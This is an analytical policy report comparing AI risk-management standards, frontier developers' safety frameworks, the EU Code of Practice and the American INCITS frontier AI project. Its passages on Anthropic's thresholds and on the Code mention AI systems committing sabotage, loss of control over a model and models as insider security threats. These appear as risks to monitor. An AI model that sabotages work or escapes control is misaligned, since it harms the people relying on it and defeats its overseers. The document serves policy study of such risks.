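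Anjinho wasn't fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open.

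The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November, having found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their work meaningfully before approving it, and was trying to involve more of civil society. Her decision substantially vindicates the Commission and answers the charge that nobody supervises the standards.

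The Ombudsman criticised the lack of openness, made several suggestions, and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent. She made the request public on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Commission doesn't have to comply, since an Ombudsman's findings aren't legally binding. The request also came late for the risk management standard, because the German public comment period on the draft had already ended.

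## Frontier safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice compared with risk standards

The European standards being prepared cover high-risk systems such as hiring tools, but not the general-purpose models that many of those systems run on. For the most capable of these models, the closest equivalents to a risk management standard are frontier safety frameworks, which developers write for themselves, and the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out what a signatory's framework must contain.

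A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more companies promised to write one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had kept the promise and six that hadn't.

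Most frameworks use capability thresholds, levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two. A model with "High" capability could worsen existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards during development too.

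### One framework in detail

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. For each of the policy's four thresholds, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
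|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections, including automatic filters, vetted access for trusted users and rewards for finding ways past the filters | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| The model can replace the few specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, with much stronger security |
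| People rely heavily on an AI system that has enough access and ability to commit sabotage, making a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its systems' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out such sabotage |
| The model automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams | Log all critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security projects and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

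The fourth threshold has the most precise definition. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

None of the four thresholds concerns finding software flaws, so Firm A's model wouldn't cross one by doing so. OpenAI does track cybersecurity, along with biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

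The policy contains little about evaluations, the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will be decisive or which safeguards will be enough. It asks instead for a strong argument, and concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as one. It would like third parties to judge these arguments, probably governments eventually, and auditors and standards bodies until then.

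Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps under the policy. The Risk Reports assess overall risk by considering capabilities, possible routes to harm and safeguards together, and explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. The Roadmaps set public goals that are not hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress against them.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision, and Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, though the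 board can reverse the decision.

Anthropic's thresholds were more binding before February 2026. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required specified safeguards before the release of any model that passed a threshold. Version 3 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development.

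GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. But every developer can make Anthropic's argument about the others, and the medical standard has no counterpart to it. Under that standard, a pump manufacturer is supposed to compare its product with the state of the art, and its pump doesn't become acceptable because a worse one is on the market.

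### Which steps of a risk standard are there

The table below sets Anthropic's policy against the usual steps of a risk management standard. The last column is a judgement.

| Step | What Anthropic's policy offers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and intended use | Catastrophic risks only, with no description of particular uses | Thin |
| Risk criteria | Phrases such as "significantly more likely", without a probability | Missing as a measurable limit |
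| Risk identification | Four threats chosen in advance | Thin |
| Risk analysis | Risk Reports that connect capabilities, threats and safeguards | Present |
| Risk evaluation | A judgement about whether benefits justify risks | Thin, because there is no fixed limit to compare with |
| Risk treatment | Named safeguards and security measures | Present |
| Residual risk | An overall assessment in each Risk Report | Present, but again without a limit |
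| Review and improvement | Roadmaps, reports and frequent revisions | Present |

Anthropic issued five versions of its frontier safety framework between February and July 2026. An ISO committee would need years to do the same, so frameworks can keep up with the technology much better than ISO standards can. But the company can also lower its own requirements quickly, without a ballot or a public enquiry.

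The Oxford-led paper *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five earlier frameworks with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and safety standards such as ISO 14971. The frameworks came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

They found that the frameworks had some useful features that general standards lack. Microsoft, for instance, runs a quick check for early signs of a dangerous capability and does a deeper assessment only if it finds them. Some frameworks also include incident reporting, testing by outsiders and staged releases.

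The gaps were mostly in the reasoning that connects these measures to risk. The frameworks rarely defined risk or explained why thresholds were set where they were. Several promised a "holistic" assessment without saying what that meant. It was also unclear whether a given level represented the same risk in one domain, such as biological weapons, as in another. Where a developer relied on results from a similar model, the comparison found no sign that differences between the models were checked systematically, as ISO 14971 requires for similar devices.

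Companies have since filled some gaps. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework now includes systematic risk identification and explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic's Risk Reports are also newer than the comparison. But deciding whether a risk is acceptable still requires something to compare it with, and a capability threshold can't be used for that.

### Capability thresholds and risk criteria

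A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk criterion states how much probability and severity of harm is tolerable. To judge whether a model that reaches a capability threshold meets a risk criterion, a developer also needs to know how many people will try to misuse the model and how many of them its safeguards will stop.

Suppose tests show that a model raises an attacker's chance of shutting down a hospital's computers by one percentage point, and that this is exactly the developer's capability threshold. Each successful attack does $50 million of damage. The expected number of extra attacks is the number of attackers, multiplied by the share who get past the safeguards, multiplied by 0.01. (All the figures are illustrative, and the chance of at least one attack assumes that attacks are independent.)

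| Attackers who try to use the model each year | Share who get past the safeguards | Expected extra attacks a year | Chance of at least one | Expected extra damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% | $0.5 million |
| 100 | 50% | 0.5 | 39% | $25 million |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 | 63% | $50 million |
| 10,000 | 50% | 50 | Nearly 100% | $2.5 billion |

The model is the same in every row, but the expected damage varies by a factor of 5,000. If the risk criterion were a 5 per cent chance of an extra attack each year, only the first row would meet it.

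The threshold can even rank models in the wrong order of risk. A model half as helpful to attackers would fall below the threshold, so it might get only weak safeguards. With 10,000 attackers, half of whom get past those safeguards, it would cause 25 extra attacks a year, compared with one a century for the more capable model in the first row.

Basing thresholds on capabilities is practical because developers can test a model before release but can't count its future attackers. Requiring better safeguards above the threshold also controls one of the other risk factors, but this approach still leaves out the number of attackers, which can grow while the model stays the same.

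*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* makes the same criticism. Ziosi and colleagues contrast capability thresholds with the criteria of the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. They sort the field's unsolved problems into three kinds:

- The science is unsettled. For example, nobody has an agreed way to make evaluations valid and reproducible as models improve.
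- AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or challenges it. Tying acceptance criteria to actual harms is in this group.
- People broadly know what to do but don't do it well. The paper puts inconsistent use of acceptance criteria here.

The labels matter because each kind of problem needs a different remedy. More research won't help much if companies are ignoring a method that works, and writing a standard won't settle an open scientific question. Some labels are debatable. For example, the paper treats the lack of a common baseline for marginal risk as an implementation failure, but developers haven't agreed on what the baseline should be, so there is nothing to implement yet.

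According to the paper, frameworks usually assess whether risk is acceptable in each domain separately and don't explain how to judge the total. If a model's risk is barely acceptable for cyberattacks, for biological weapons and for manipulation, it is unclear whether its overall risk is acceptable. The risks are difficult to add up because they involve different kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and violations of rights. Frameworks also often lack a safety margin in case tests underestimate a model or safeguards fail.

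### From a risk tolerance to a required safeguard

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose that a developer first state its risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. They would prefer to express this as probability multiplied by severity. Where severity is hard to measure, they accept a probability for a scenario described in words, such as no more than a 10 per cent chance a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

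The developer then uses a model of how the harm would happen to translate the tolerance into thresholds for two measurable indicators. The key risk indicator, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, is a proxy for the danger. The key control indicator, such as the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, is a proxy for the safeguards' strength. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet a matching one.

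Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. In the hospital example, suppose the developer tolerates one extra attack in ten years and expects 10,000 attackers a year. If the model raises each attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, the safeguards must stop all but one attacker in 1,000. If the best safeguards available let through one in 100, the developer can release only a model that raises the chance by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in the second situation, because they have few effective safeguards against the worst risks and mainly control how capable the model is.

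If the developer can't meet the control threshold, it has to stop development until it can. To avoid expensive delays, it can do most of the modelling before the final training run. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for new risks then have to wait until the model exists.

Campos and colleagues say that, in principle, a regulator should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do for crashes. Until one does, they want each developer to set and publish its own. A developer could still choose a lax figure, which is also a weakness of ISO 31000, but outsiders could at least see it.

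### Estimating the numbers

Several groups have tried to supply the probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into steps, estimates the risk without AI, and then uses experts' estimates of how much a model of a given ability would change each step. The experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, using a procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. They can skip quantities that AI would hardly affect. The nuclear industry uses experts in a similar way.

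*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It measures a model's ability by its results on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. It separates increases in the success rate of attacks from increases in their number, and examines which steps contribute most to the increase in harm and to the uncertainty. It also compares estimates by human experts with estimates by language models playing experts. The language models are faster and cheaper, but a dozen simulated experts from one model probably share its mistakes, so their estimates aren't independent.

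Critics object that such figures are spurious. Many of the worst risks have no record of past events, and a number can conceal how little anyone knows. ISO 31000 warns that quantitative results can mislead. Errors also build up when an analyst multiplies estimates. Suppose a scenario has five steps and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of about 12. If every estimate is off by the full factor of three in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 243. A developer that wants to release a model can also choose inputs within those ranges that make the risk look low.

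Campos and colleagues reply that developers already set a tolerance implicitly when they choose their safeguards, but in a form that outsiders can't read. A company that expects 10,000 attackers and releases the model with safeguards that let through 1 per cent has accepted about one extra attack a year, even if nobody there calculated that figure.

The reply shows that avoiding numbers doesn't avoid the judgement, but it doesn't make the numbers more accurate. How accurate they need to be depends on their use. A developer comparing two safeguards hardly needs to know how many attackers there are, because halving the share who get through halves the expected harm whatever their number. It does need to know this to claim that a risk is below a fixed limit. If its best estimate is uncertain by a factor of 12, that estimate should be at most a twelfth of the limit. For catastrophic risks the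 uncertainty is probably much larger, so a developer may be unable to show that it meets any reasonable limit, a problem that a qualitative threshold would conceal.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI measured how far companies are from this approach. They scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, and within each group the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought most important. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

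| Group of criteria | Best company | Median | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 51% |

The last column shows what a company could score by copying the best existing commitment on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores are low because companies haven't adopted known practices, whereas good methods for risk analysis may not exist yet. The 28 per cent for risk analysis is probably too low, however. It equals OpenAI's score, but on one risk analysis criterion OpenAI scored 10 per cent and G42, a company from Abu Dhabi, scored 90. Combining the best commitments should therefore produce a higher score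 than OpenAI's, and companies may have more to learn from one another about risk analysis than the table suggests.

No company stated a tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Three, including OpenAI and xAI, defined severity at least partly in figures, but not probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count under xAI's definition but probably not under OpenAI's. Neither company said how likely such an event would have to be for the company to hold back a model.

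The study also found that some commitments had become weaker. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the example of doubling the rate of progress from its threshold for AI research.

The scores measure documents, and a company can do more or less than its document promises. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results its framework had promised. Wording also has a large effect on rankings. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, which looked at wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which included the promise to pause that the company later dropped.

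SaferAI isn't a neutral judge of its own benchmark either. Its staff wrote the proposal on which the criteria are based, and the study discloses that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its own framework. SaferAI researchers also co-wrote both Oxford-led papers. The agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than if four separate groups had reached the same conclusions.

Vague commitments matter more now that laws refer to frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. A company that makes fewer specific commitments is less likely to violate them, so the fine could encourage vagueness unless something else determines what a framework must contain.

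### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice explains how to meet those duties. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the work began. The first European AI standard took 38 months. The Code's drafters could move faster partly because they had to listen to objections but didn't need consensus or the votes of national bodies.

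The chapter's ten commitments follow the order of a risk management standard more closely than the companies' own frameworks do. A signatory must write a framework and then, for each model, identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, a step that most of the twelve frameworks lacked.

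The signatory sets its criteria for acceptable risk in advance and includes a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that miss some of its abilities, and people getting around safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, withhold the model or withdraw it.

The signatory also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with its reasons for going ahead. The signatory must involve independent external assessors under certain conditions, monitor the model after release, assign responsibility for risks within the company, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

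The Code doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. A signatory can define its risk levels by capability and express an estimate as a probability, a cell in a matrix or a word such as "moderate". Firm A and Firm B could probably both write a framework that fits the Code. Under the Code, unlike ISO 31000, a public authority receives their reasoning and can challenge it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers that breach the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ISO 14971 was workable for medical devices partly because outsiders reviewed the manufacturer's judgement. The Code partly provides for such review, as long as the AI Office has enough experts to read the reports critically.

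Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. Mistral was one of the six companies that hadn't published the framework they promised in Seoul, so signing was a larger step for it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

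Under the Act, the Code is a temporary substitute for a harmonised standard. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until such a standard is published, but only the standard would give them a presumption of conformity. The Commission does not appear to have requested one for general-purpose models, and the committee that would probably write it is still finishing its drafts for high-risk systems. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for the quality management standard, the new standard would appear in March 2030. A separate American project aims to write a standard for frontier developers.

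## The American project for a frontier AI risk standard

An American committee is trying to write a standard on much the same subject as the EU's Code of Practice. Unlike the Code's drafters, the committee needs to reach consensus. If it succeeds, laws, contracts and auditors can refer to the standard. Some researchers think it is too early to write such a standard, and the companies it would cover have a good deal of influence over it.

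### NIST's voluntary framework

The committee can build on work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the US Department of Commerce. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress asked for one. The framework divides risk management into four functions. The last column of the table below applies them to Firm A, whose model is good at finding software flaws.

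| Function | What the organisation does | What Firm A might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | Name the executive who decides on releases |
| Map | Describes a system's uses and the people it could affect | List the hospitals that run vulnerable software |
| Measure | Tests and tracks the risks it has mapped | Test how well the model finds unknown flaws |
| Manage | Ranks the risks and responds to them | Add identity checks or withhold the model |

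Like ISO 31000, the framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

*The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) calls the framework a voluntary resource, and NIST has no power to make AI developers use it. The framework also isn't a consensus standard, because NIST held workshops and took public comments but chose the final wording itself, without a vote by a committee of interested parties. NIST's information technology laboratory has a consensus procedure for writing American National Standards, but didn't use it for the framework. The procedure requires the laboratory to announce each project, explain why it is needed and identify the groups with a stake in it (NIST, 2025).

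As a result, the government can change the text without a ballot. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity and equity, as NIST (2026) reported to its advisory committee. Schlenoff's slides from July 2026 still list only version 1.0.

In July 2024, NIST added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI. It covers twelve risks, from false statements and copyright infringement to help with making weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. That breadth is useful to a bank choosing a chatbot, but the profile gives a frontier developer little help in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues for governing AI mainly through private standards, but calls NIST's body of work "at most, only a first step".

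NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, works more directly on frontier models. It evaluates American and foreign models, and has access to some of them before release through voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI has also drafted guidance on benchmark tests of language models (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*). In February 2026, NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which Schlenoff says have no consensus standards yet.

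NIST is also trying to speed up the work of standards bodies. In its "zero drafts" pilot, it collects views on a subject, writes a full draft and plans to hand it to a standards body. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) invited comments until 16 September on a draft about how developers should document AI for the public. Another zero draft covers testing. Starting from a full draft can save a committee months of writing, though its members still have to agree on every requirement.

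### INCITS 594202x

ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced the frontier project on 16 June. The project is titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI" and numbered INCITS 594202x, where "202x" stands for the publication year, which is not yet known. It covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and the risks they may pose to public safety and security, such as advanced cyberattacks or biological threats. This scope probably includes Firm A's model but would exclude a biased hiring tool.

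INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, is one of the private standards developers that ANSI accredits. Its *Standards Activity for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* describes it as affiliated with ITI, a trade association for technology companies. INCITS's AI committee also prepares the American position in SC 42, the international AI committee, so the United States could later propose the finished text as an international standard.

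Under ANSI's rules, INCITS must allow anyone with a direct interest to take part, and it must release the draft for public review and try to resolve objections. ANSI checks whether INCITS followed this procedure, not whether the method in the standard would prevent a disaster.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that frontier developers founded in 2023, has a prominent role in the project. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, is one of two people quoted in the announcement, and he moderated the session on the project at ANSI's summit in July. The Forum already publishes guidance on how to set capability thresholds and what a safety framework should contain. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* says this work "draws heavily on the expertise of the FMF's member firms" and on outside experts. A committee looking for existing text on frontier risk would find much of it in the Forum's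 guidance.

ANSI invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join, but its announcement doesn't list the committee's members. The summit panel had speakers from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. Before the summit, ANSI (2026) called the framework "newly approved". This must mean that INCITS had approved the project, because six days earlier ANSI was still recruiting people to develop the framework. ANSI gave no timetable, and the project appears to be at the drafting stage.

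### Problems raised at the July summit

Speakers in Denver on 29 July argued that risk assessment is an established practice and that much of the work is fitting AI into it. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) also records three problems they discussed.

One question was how threat models and capability thresholds can stand in for data that don't exist. A threat model sets out who might attack, what they want and what they need at each step. For an attack on a hospital, it might show that criminals can already get into the network but can't write software that spreads through it. The developer would then know which of the AI model's skills to test and guard. But a threat model doesn't show how often anyone will try, and two competent teams may write quite different ones. A standard could at least require developers to record their assumptions, have outsiders challenge them and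 revise them when an incident proves one wrong.

Another problem was making the requirements abstract enough to last but specific enough to check. "The developer shall manage the risk of cyberattacks" will still make sense in 2040, but a developer could meet it by doing almost anything. "The model shall score below 40 per cent on the hacking benchmark Cybench" is simple to check, but the benchmark will soon be too easy to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Between these extremes, a standard could require the developer to test before release whether the model can break into a well-defended network, with experts trying to bring out its full ability. This requirement would last longer than a benchmark score, but an auditor would have to judge which networks are well defended and whether the experts tried hard enough.

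The speakers also discussed how to assess conformity when a system keeps changing. A certificate for one version of a model is weak evidence about a version with new training or more tools. The committee could list the changes that require a new assessment, but a change that looks minor, such as letting a model run for a week instead of an hour, may matter more than months of extra training.

### The case for waiting

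A good standard usually depends on agreement about what works, a subject that changes little for years, and existing practice worth copying. People who think it is too early for a frontier AI standard say the field lacks all three.

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in large language models as their case. Researchers know a good deal about measuring bias in a tool that sorts people into groups, because they can count, for example, who gets a job interview. They agree much less about what makes a model's text fair, and a consensus-based committee needs some agreement to start from. Ziosi and colleagues found the same weakness in evaluations for severe risks.

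Mueller and Yoo fear that premature AI standards would go unused, as the OSI computer networking standards did, or, if companies adopted them, give only an illusion of safety. ISO planned OSI in the 1980s, with support from many governments, before engineers had tried much of it in practice, and the result was too complicated. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a less formal group, looked for working versions before it approved a protocol, and its protocols became the basis of the internet.

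A networking standard gets quick feedback because computers either connect or they don't, but a standard meant to prevent a rare disaster could be useless for years before anyone noticed. Roberts and Ziosi add that companies needed internet standards to make their products work together, whereas safety standards mostly protect other people, so companies have less reason to develop good ones without outside pressure. Waiting for proven practice could therefore mean waiting until accidents show which practices work. Some useful requirements also don't depend on unsettled science. For example, a standard could require a developer to write down its limit on risk before it sees the test results, which doesn't take a better theory of evaluations.

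The objection that AI keeps changing is strongest against rules that describe the technology. Mueller and Yoo recount that the first draft of the EU's AI Act assumed each AI system would have a particular use, and that lawmakers had to rework it after ChatGPT came out. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that relied on a threshold for training compute. Within months, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less compute. But companies change more slowly than models, so a rule about who may approve a release, and what evidence they must read first, can still apply after many generations of models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that developers' frameworks already have to account for capabilities and risks that haven't emerged.

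The risk that a standard would entrench weak practice is harder to dismiss, given the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave developers' frameworks. A consensus committee might settle on what most developers already do, and companies could then cite their conformity as proof that they had been careful. But a standard that combined the best existing commitments would score nearly three times as high as the typical framework, and each commitment in it would be one that a developer had already made. Practice can also get worse without a standard, as it did when several companies weakened their frameworks.

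The case for waiting is convincing if the standard would be full of test scores and numerical thresholds, but weak if it would cover how developers make and record decisions. Roberts and Ziosi similarly want traditional standards bodies to deal with well-established, "trailing-edge" issues and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to faster organisations. On that view, the INCITS project has a risky subject, because the unique risks of frontier AI are leading-edge. The committee could still write mostly about established methods for managing them.

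### Ten doublings in one drafting cycle

Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. AI progress over such periods can be measured by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks.

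The growth factor over a drafting period is 2 raised to the number of doublings. A 36-month period has ten doublings, so the factor is 2^10, or 1,024. The last column below starts from 27 hours and assumes that the trend continues and that a working year has 2,000 hours.

| Drafting time | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | Horizon at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months (roughly the EU Code of Practice) | 2.5 | About 6 times | 150 hours, or about a month's work |
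| 18 months | 5 | 32 times | 860 hours, or five months' work |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times | 2,700 hours, or 1.4 years' work |
| 36 months | 10 | About 1,000 times | 28,000 hours, or 14 years' work |

The last row is not a forecast, because the trend may slow down or speed up, and METR says these abilities are getting harder to measure. A thousandfold increase in time horizon also doesn't mean a thousandfold increase in danger. But even if doubling took six months, the horizon would grow 64-fold in 36 months. A committee that started when models could do about three days' work would publish its standard when they could do most of a year's work.

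AI models keep advancing after a standard is published. If a committee spent three years on a standard and left it unchanged for two more, the models in use at the end would be nearly 17 doublings ahead of the ones its members knew at the start.

### Ways to keep up

The simplest remedy is to write requirements that don't depend on what models can do. For example, the standard could require a developer to set its criteria before testing, have someone outside the project team review the results, and reassess the risk after any important change. But as with ISO/IEC 42001, a developer could follow every step and still choose a lax limit. Process requirements can also contain hidden assumptions about what models can do. If a developer only has to meet a rule by the time of public release, the rule doesn't address a model that is already dangerous when only the company's own staff are using it.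 A rule that engineers must review safety-critical code assumes they can understand it, which may not be true if models write most of it.

Another remedy, which Roberts and Ziosi favour, is to keep the technical details in short, separate documents that an expert group can replace quickly. For instance, the standard might require a developer to test for dangerous biological knowledge and refer to one of these documents for the current test methods. Government AI institutes and industry consortia such as MLCommons, which publishes benchmarks, already write documents of this kind.

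If the standard cites a particular edition of the specification, it will soon require outdated tests. If it cites whatever edition is current, the group that maintains the specification can change what developers have to do without asking the committee. That would be acceptable if CAISI maintained the specification with public input, but less so if the developers' own association did. Roberts and Ziosi warn of a related problem with ISO's faster routes to publication, where less scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process. They also consider these routes still too slow for AI.

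The committee could also revise the whole standard often. ANSI allows "continuous maintenance", in which anyone can propose a change at any time and the committee must consider it on a published schedule. But on METR's trend, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so even annual revision would leave the standard well behind. Constant revision also favours organisations that can afford to attend every meeting. Roberts and Ziosi heard that efforts to include more people had slowed committees down, because newcomers reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

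Frequent revision would make a standard easier to weaken as well as to improve. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have a federal regulator review minimum standards on a fixed cycle and never lower the margin of safety from one cycle to the next. The regulator could still relax a technical rule if better science made it unnecessary. This is a sensible safeguard, but the risk is so hard to measure that people will disagree about whether a new rule offers the same margin as the old one.

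Combining these remedies would probably work best. A committee could spend two years writing the steps a developer must follow, since those should last, while a public body updated the test methods every few months.

### How American law could give a standard force

The standard INCITS is developing will be voluntary. Mueller and Yoo think that lawsuits, public criticism and the threat of regulation give companies good reasons to adopt voluntary standards. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed were less hopeful and said few organisations had adopted international AI standards. In some industries, a few large buyers can require suppliers to get certified, but a frontier developer sells to so many kinds of customer that no single buyer has that power.

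Three states have passed laws on frontier AI that could help. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. It doesn't require the developer to follow any particular standard. But California can fine a developer that violates its own framework, so if Firm A were large enough to fall under the law and wrote that it follows INCITS 594, it would have to do so. If it wrote instead that it had read the standard and preferred its own method, California would have little basis to object under the law.

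New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) states that the three laws share requirements and proposes them as the foundation for a federal law. ARI agrees that the laws were necessary but points out that they "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy". A consensus standard could fill that gap if a legislature required developers to meet it.

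Legislators can also reward companies for following a standard. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. This gives companies a legal reason to follow voluntary guidance, but a weak standard could protect a company that had taken few precautions.

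OpenAI's proposal would give standards a larger role. CAISI would develop them, certify outside assessors and evaluate the most capable models before release. Every year, large developers would also hire an independent auditor who works to common standards. But CAISI could only recommend safeguards, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposed federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

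In early August 2026, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* noted that no law or proposal required developers' safety practices to be adequate. Congress has since received stronger proposals. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described three, none of which has passed. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

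| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
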